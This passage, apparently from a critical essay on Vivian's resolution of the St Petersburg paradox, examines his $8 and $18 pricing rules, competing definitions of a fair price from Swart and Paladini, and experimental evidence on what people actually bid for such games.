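A better generator would avoid repetition in any run that people can carry out, but it would still limit how long a game could last. According to a 2016 column on simulating the game from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, a random number generator differs from a coin. A coin has no physical limit on how many times in a row it can land the same way. A generator of this kind has a fixed number of internal states and must eventually repeat, so a program that uses one has a longest possible game and a largest possible prize. Vivian wants to use the computer to show what the St Petersburg game itself does, but strictly speaking such a program can only play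 a version with a finite expected value.

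## What players offer and what a seller should charge

To show that there is no paradox, Vivian needs a price that Paul, the player, can reasonably offer and one that Peter, the seller, can afford to accept. He thinks the expected value is of little help to Paul in a single game, so he uses the chances of winning instead.

### The $8 rule

Vivian pictures a barrel holding millions of balls, marked with the game's prizes in proportion to their probabilities. Paul draws one ball. Vivian reasons that since 93.75% of the balls pay $8 or less, Paul does not expect to win more than $8. He should therefore not be prepared to lose more than that, and will offer about $8.

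This is a decent reason not to pay more than $8, but not a reason to pay as much as $8. A player who pays $8 loses money in 87.5% of games, breaks even in 6.25% and comes out ahead in 6.25%. The choice of 93.75% is also arbitrary. The same reasoning gives $4 with 87.5%, $32 with 98.4% and $512 with 99.9%.

Vivian allows a range of $4 to $32 for the game and says this agrees with "the collective wisdom of history". That wisdom consists mostly of figures that theorists such as Daniel Bernoulli, Cramer and Allais reached by different methods, rather than prices that anyone paid. He reports in an endnote that his own students never offered more than a few dollars, and that some offered nothing, even though the game always pays at least $1.

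The rule does worse on simpler bets. It sets the price at the smallest amount that covers at least 93.75% of the outcomes. A coin bet that pays $1 for heads and nothing for tails would cost $1, so the player could never make a profit. A 5% chance of $1,000 has an expected value of $50, but its price would be zero because it pays nothing 95% of the time. With a 7% chance, the price would be $1,000.

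Vivian's own example of a house leads to the same difficulty. The house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction each year, so a year almost always passes without a loss, and the rule values a year's insurance at nothing. If the house is worth $200,000, the expected loss is $20 a year, and many owners would pay more than that for cover. Vivian uses the example to contrast the owner, who will probably never suffer a loss, with an insurer of a million such houses, which expects to pay for about 100 every year. The contrast is correct, but the insurer gets the figure of 100 by multiplying the risk to one house by a million. It can set a premium because the expected loss on one house is finite and stays the same however many houses it insures.

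One could still defend ignoring rare prizes without also ignoring rare losses. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, concludes that it is prudent to insure against unlikely disasters but rational to wager no significant amount on unlikely events. That would justify both Paul's caution and the homeowner's insurance. But Peter would still have to account for the rare prizes, because they are losses to him.

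### The casino's price

In the 2013 paper, Vivian defines a game's fair value as the casino's break-even price, at which entry fees equal payouts, and distinguishes it from what gamblers are willing to pay. His 2003 example is a casino that expects to sell 2^20 games (1,048,576) in a year. He calculates that at $8 a game it would certainly lose at least $3 on each, or more than $3 million in all. He advises Peter, the seller, to charge $18 (k/2 + 8, where 2^k is the number of games) to be 93.75% confident of avoiding a loss.

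Paul offers $8 and Peter wants $18, so they don't play. An insurance premium can satisfy both sides because it is more than the insurer's expected loss and less than the most the owner will pay, but no price satisfies both Paul and Peter. The definition also makes the fair value of Paul's one ticket depend, oddly, on how many other people visit the casino that year.

The $18 charge is riskier than Vivian thinks. His 6.25% chance of a loss assumes that each outcome occurs in exact proportion to its probability. When the outcomes vary randomly, the chance that the average prize exceeds $18 is about 11%. In a typical year the average prize would be a little over $11, and the casino would keep about $7 million of its $18.9 million in fees. But each year there is about a 3% chance of a single prize of $33.6 million or more, which exceeds all the fees combined. A higher fee makes a loss less likely,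 but the expected loss remains infinite.

An ordinary casino can reduce its risk by selling more games, but Peter can't, because the leftover term λ doesn't shrink as the number of games grows, as Vivian points out. Peter therefore needs an $8 margin on every game, however many he sells, on top of a k/2 that rises by 50 cents each time the number of games doubles. That rise poses little threat, since at a million games a year the typical average would take about 11,000 years to reach $18, and the rare prizes could ruin the casino long before then.

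### Other meanings of "fair"

In reply to Vivian, Swart looks for a price that does not depend on the number of games. Swart calls Vivian's 2013 paper "very insightful" but objects that simulation gives no unique price, because each new run produces a different average. For example, the longest of Vivian's 21 runs averaged slightly less per game than the run half as long, so a seller who relied on these averages would charge less per game for the larger batch.

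Swart considers a price fair if neither side can expect a riskless profit. In finance this usually means that the price equals the expected present value of the payout, so Swart discounts later prizes. A prize won on flip t counts for only β^t of its amount, where β is between 0 and 1. With Vivian's payouts, games ending on the first, second and third flips add β/2, β²/2 and β³/2 to the price, and so on, instead of 50 cents each. The total is β/(2(1 − β)), which is $4.50 if β is 0.9 and $49.50 if β is 0.99.

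The result depends on β. If β reflects only the wait for the prize, the price is huge, because flipping a coin takes so little time. Vivian notes that a player could win $2^100 in less than five minutes. At one flip a second and 5% interest a year, Swart's formula gives more than $300 million. Swart also lets β reflect risk, and suggests that the player and the bank negotiate it. But they would then be negotiating the price, since the formula only converts β into a price. Prizes that grow faster also make the value infinite again, as they do with diminishing utility. If the prizes quadruple with each flip, the discounted sum is infinite for any β of one half or more.

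Swart has a second formula, which adjusts the probabilities of the coin as well as the prizes. The two formulas agree when β is 2/3, where both give a price of 2. In Swart's version of the game, 2 is also the smallest prize, so a player who pays it can't lose and has an even chance of a profit. The method should rule out such a chance of profit without risk. On paper, the objection fails only because a β of 2/3 treats one coin flip as a delay that reduces the value of money by a third. Swart concedes that the bank would probably not be happy with the price.

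Paladini proposes the median as the fair price, because each side is then as likely to gain as to lose. But a casino that charged the median would lose money in half of all years, and its worst losses would be far larger than its best profits. The median also has the same weakness as the $8 rule. Both depend only on how often an outcome occurs, so under either one a 5% chance of $1,000 is worth nothing.

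The definitions lead to very different prices:

| What "fair" means | One game | Each of 2^20 games |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit is zero | No finite price | No finite price |
| Probable gain or loss is small compared with total fees (Feller) | No usable price | About $10 |
| Even chance of gain or loss (Paladini) | $1 to $2 | About $11.27 |
| Seller is 93.75% confident of no loss (Vivian) | $8 | $18 |
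| No riskless profit after discounting (Swart) | Depends on β | Same as for one game |

Perhaps no price is fair to both sides. A casino that accepts all comers can't limit how many games it sells, so it faces the rare enormous prizes whatever it charges. A player, however, can run out of money. At $8 a game, the typical average prize reaches the fee only after about 11,000 games. Those games cost about $90,000, and the prizes won along the way would cover only part of that. Someone with $2,000 to spend has good reason to refuse a price that the casino already can't afford to offer. Vivian's figures of $8 and $18 fit this conclusion better than they fit his.

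### What people offered

Neugebauer ran several experiments with prizes that started at €1, as in Vivian's version. In 2007, economics students in Hannover made sealed bids with their own money. The highest bidder played the game and paid the second-highest bid, a rule that gives people no reason to bid less than the game is worth to them. Some groups bid for a game whose largest prize was €250, €1,000 or €10,000, and one group bid for a game with no limit. The median bids were all between €1.50 and €2.01, and the group with no limit didn't bid more than the others.

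A survey of 361 people, mostly students, tested lower limits. The expected values below follow from the rules of each game:

| Largest prize | €10 | €16 | €32 | €50 | €100 | €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | €2.63 | €3.00 | €3.50 | €3.78 | €4.28 | €5.98 |
| Median offer | €1 | €2 | €3 | €3 | €3 | €3 |

Offers stopped rising once the largest prize reached €32, which requires five tails in a row. These offers probably overstated what people would pay, because they were hypothetical. When the interviewers offered the game for €5 in real money, only 19 of the 99 people who had named €5 or more bought it. Bids were lower in Granada, where more than 230 students took part in real auctions. The median bid was €1.10 when the largest prize was €16 and €1.58 when it was €32. It then stayed between €1.50 and €2.00 for largest prizes up to €1,024.

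Neugebauer concludes that people treat probabilities below 1/32 as zero, as Nicolas Bernoulli had suggested. The evidence for a sharp cutoff is weaker than he claims. Most of the individual comparisons had well under a 50% chance of detecting a small difference. His combined figure of 98.6% assumes that the comparisons are independent, but many of them reuse the same group of people.

Some low bids were mistakes. In an earlier session with 115 first-year students, the median bids were below €1, although the game always pays at least that much, and Neugebauer left these bids out of his main analysis. Among people whose game had a largest prize of €32 or more, bids also rose with income, by 75 cents for each step on an eight-step scale. Daniel Bernoulli's theory predicts such a link, but Vivian's formula does not include a player's wealth.

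### Refusing a game with a finite value

The most awkward experiment for Vivian uses only finite games. In *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008) offered 30 people at the University of Magdeburg nine games, with maximums of one to nine flips. Prizes started at €2, twice Vivian's, and a game without heads paid nothing. The expected value in euros therefore equalled the maximum number of flips, and each game cost 25 cents less than its expected value. Participants used their own money, and a random draw decided which one of their nine decisions counted.

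Someone who cared only about expected value would have accepted all nine games. These are the shares who accepted:

| Maximum flips | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €0.75 | €1.75 | €2.75 | €3.75 | €4.75 | €5.75 | €6.75 | €7.75 | €8.75 |
| Accepted | 87% | 87% | 80% | 63% | 53% | 43% | 27% | 20% | 17% |

Of the 30 people, 26 refused at least one game, and 83% of the 30 turned down a nine-flip game at a price below its expected value. Nobody disputes that expected value, and the game requires neither endless play nor a bank with unlimited funds.

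Vivian attributes the gap between offers and expected value to the Bernoullis getting the expected value wrong. In this experiment the expected value is right, and the gap is still there. So even if he had found an error in the infinite sum, he would still need to explain why people avoid bets like these. He could reply that he expects offers only to be of the same order as the expected value, and that the people who refused might have paid €4 or €5. The experiment can't rule this out, because it tested only one price per game. But Neugebauer's bidders offered a median of €2 for a game with a largest prize of €10,000 and an expected value of more than €7.

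Diminishing utility doesn't account for all the refusals either. Under Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, a person should refuse the nine-flip game at €8.75 if they own less than about €1,660, which could describe many students. But they should refuse the six-flip game at €5.75 only if they own less than about €155, and 57% refused it. A simpler explanation is that people dislike bets they will probably lose. The buyer of the nine-flip game loses money about 88% of the time.

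In experiments that use waiting time instead of money, people also refuse more often as the number of possible flips goes up. Neugebauer cites one by Eike Kroll and Bodo Vogt, who suggest that loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than one likes equal gains, does not drive the choices.

### More games, higher offers

Vivian's formula, unlike the standard expected value, predicts that Paul should offer more per game when he can play more games. Vivian has him offer about $9 a game for two games (the formula gives $8.50) and $17 a game for 2^18 games.

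According to Neugebauer, the biologists Benjamin Hayden and Michael Platt found in a 2009 experiment that offers rose with the number of games and came close to the median outcome. Participants considered batches of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 games, with both real and hypothetical stakes. The rise in offers is the best experimental support for Vivian, since a theory that values every batch at an infinite amount per game gives no reason for offers to change.

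But the amounts don't fit the $8 rule. With prizes starting at $1, the median offer for one game was $1.50 in the hypothetical version and $1.75 when people played for money. Vivian's other figure, k/2 + 1, fits much better. It gives $1 for one game and about $6 a game for a thousand, close to the median that the offers followed.

Rising offers don't rule out utility theory, which also predicts them. A player with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and no other money would value one game at $2 and two games at about $2.41 each, because the average of two prizes is less variable than a single prize.

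None of this settles what people ought to offer. Vivian himself thinks gamblers can't value complex games by intuition, and the same experiment gives another reason to doubt their judgement. People also offered $1.50 or $2 for truncated games, whether the limit was 3 flips or 15, although the expected value rose from $2.50 to $8.50. By Vivian's rule of thumb that offers should roughly match expected value, they offered far too little for the longer games. He can't treat the same people's offers for the full game as evidence of good judgement without explaining why their judgement failed on the easier ones.
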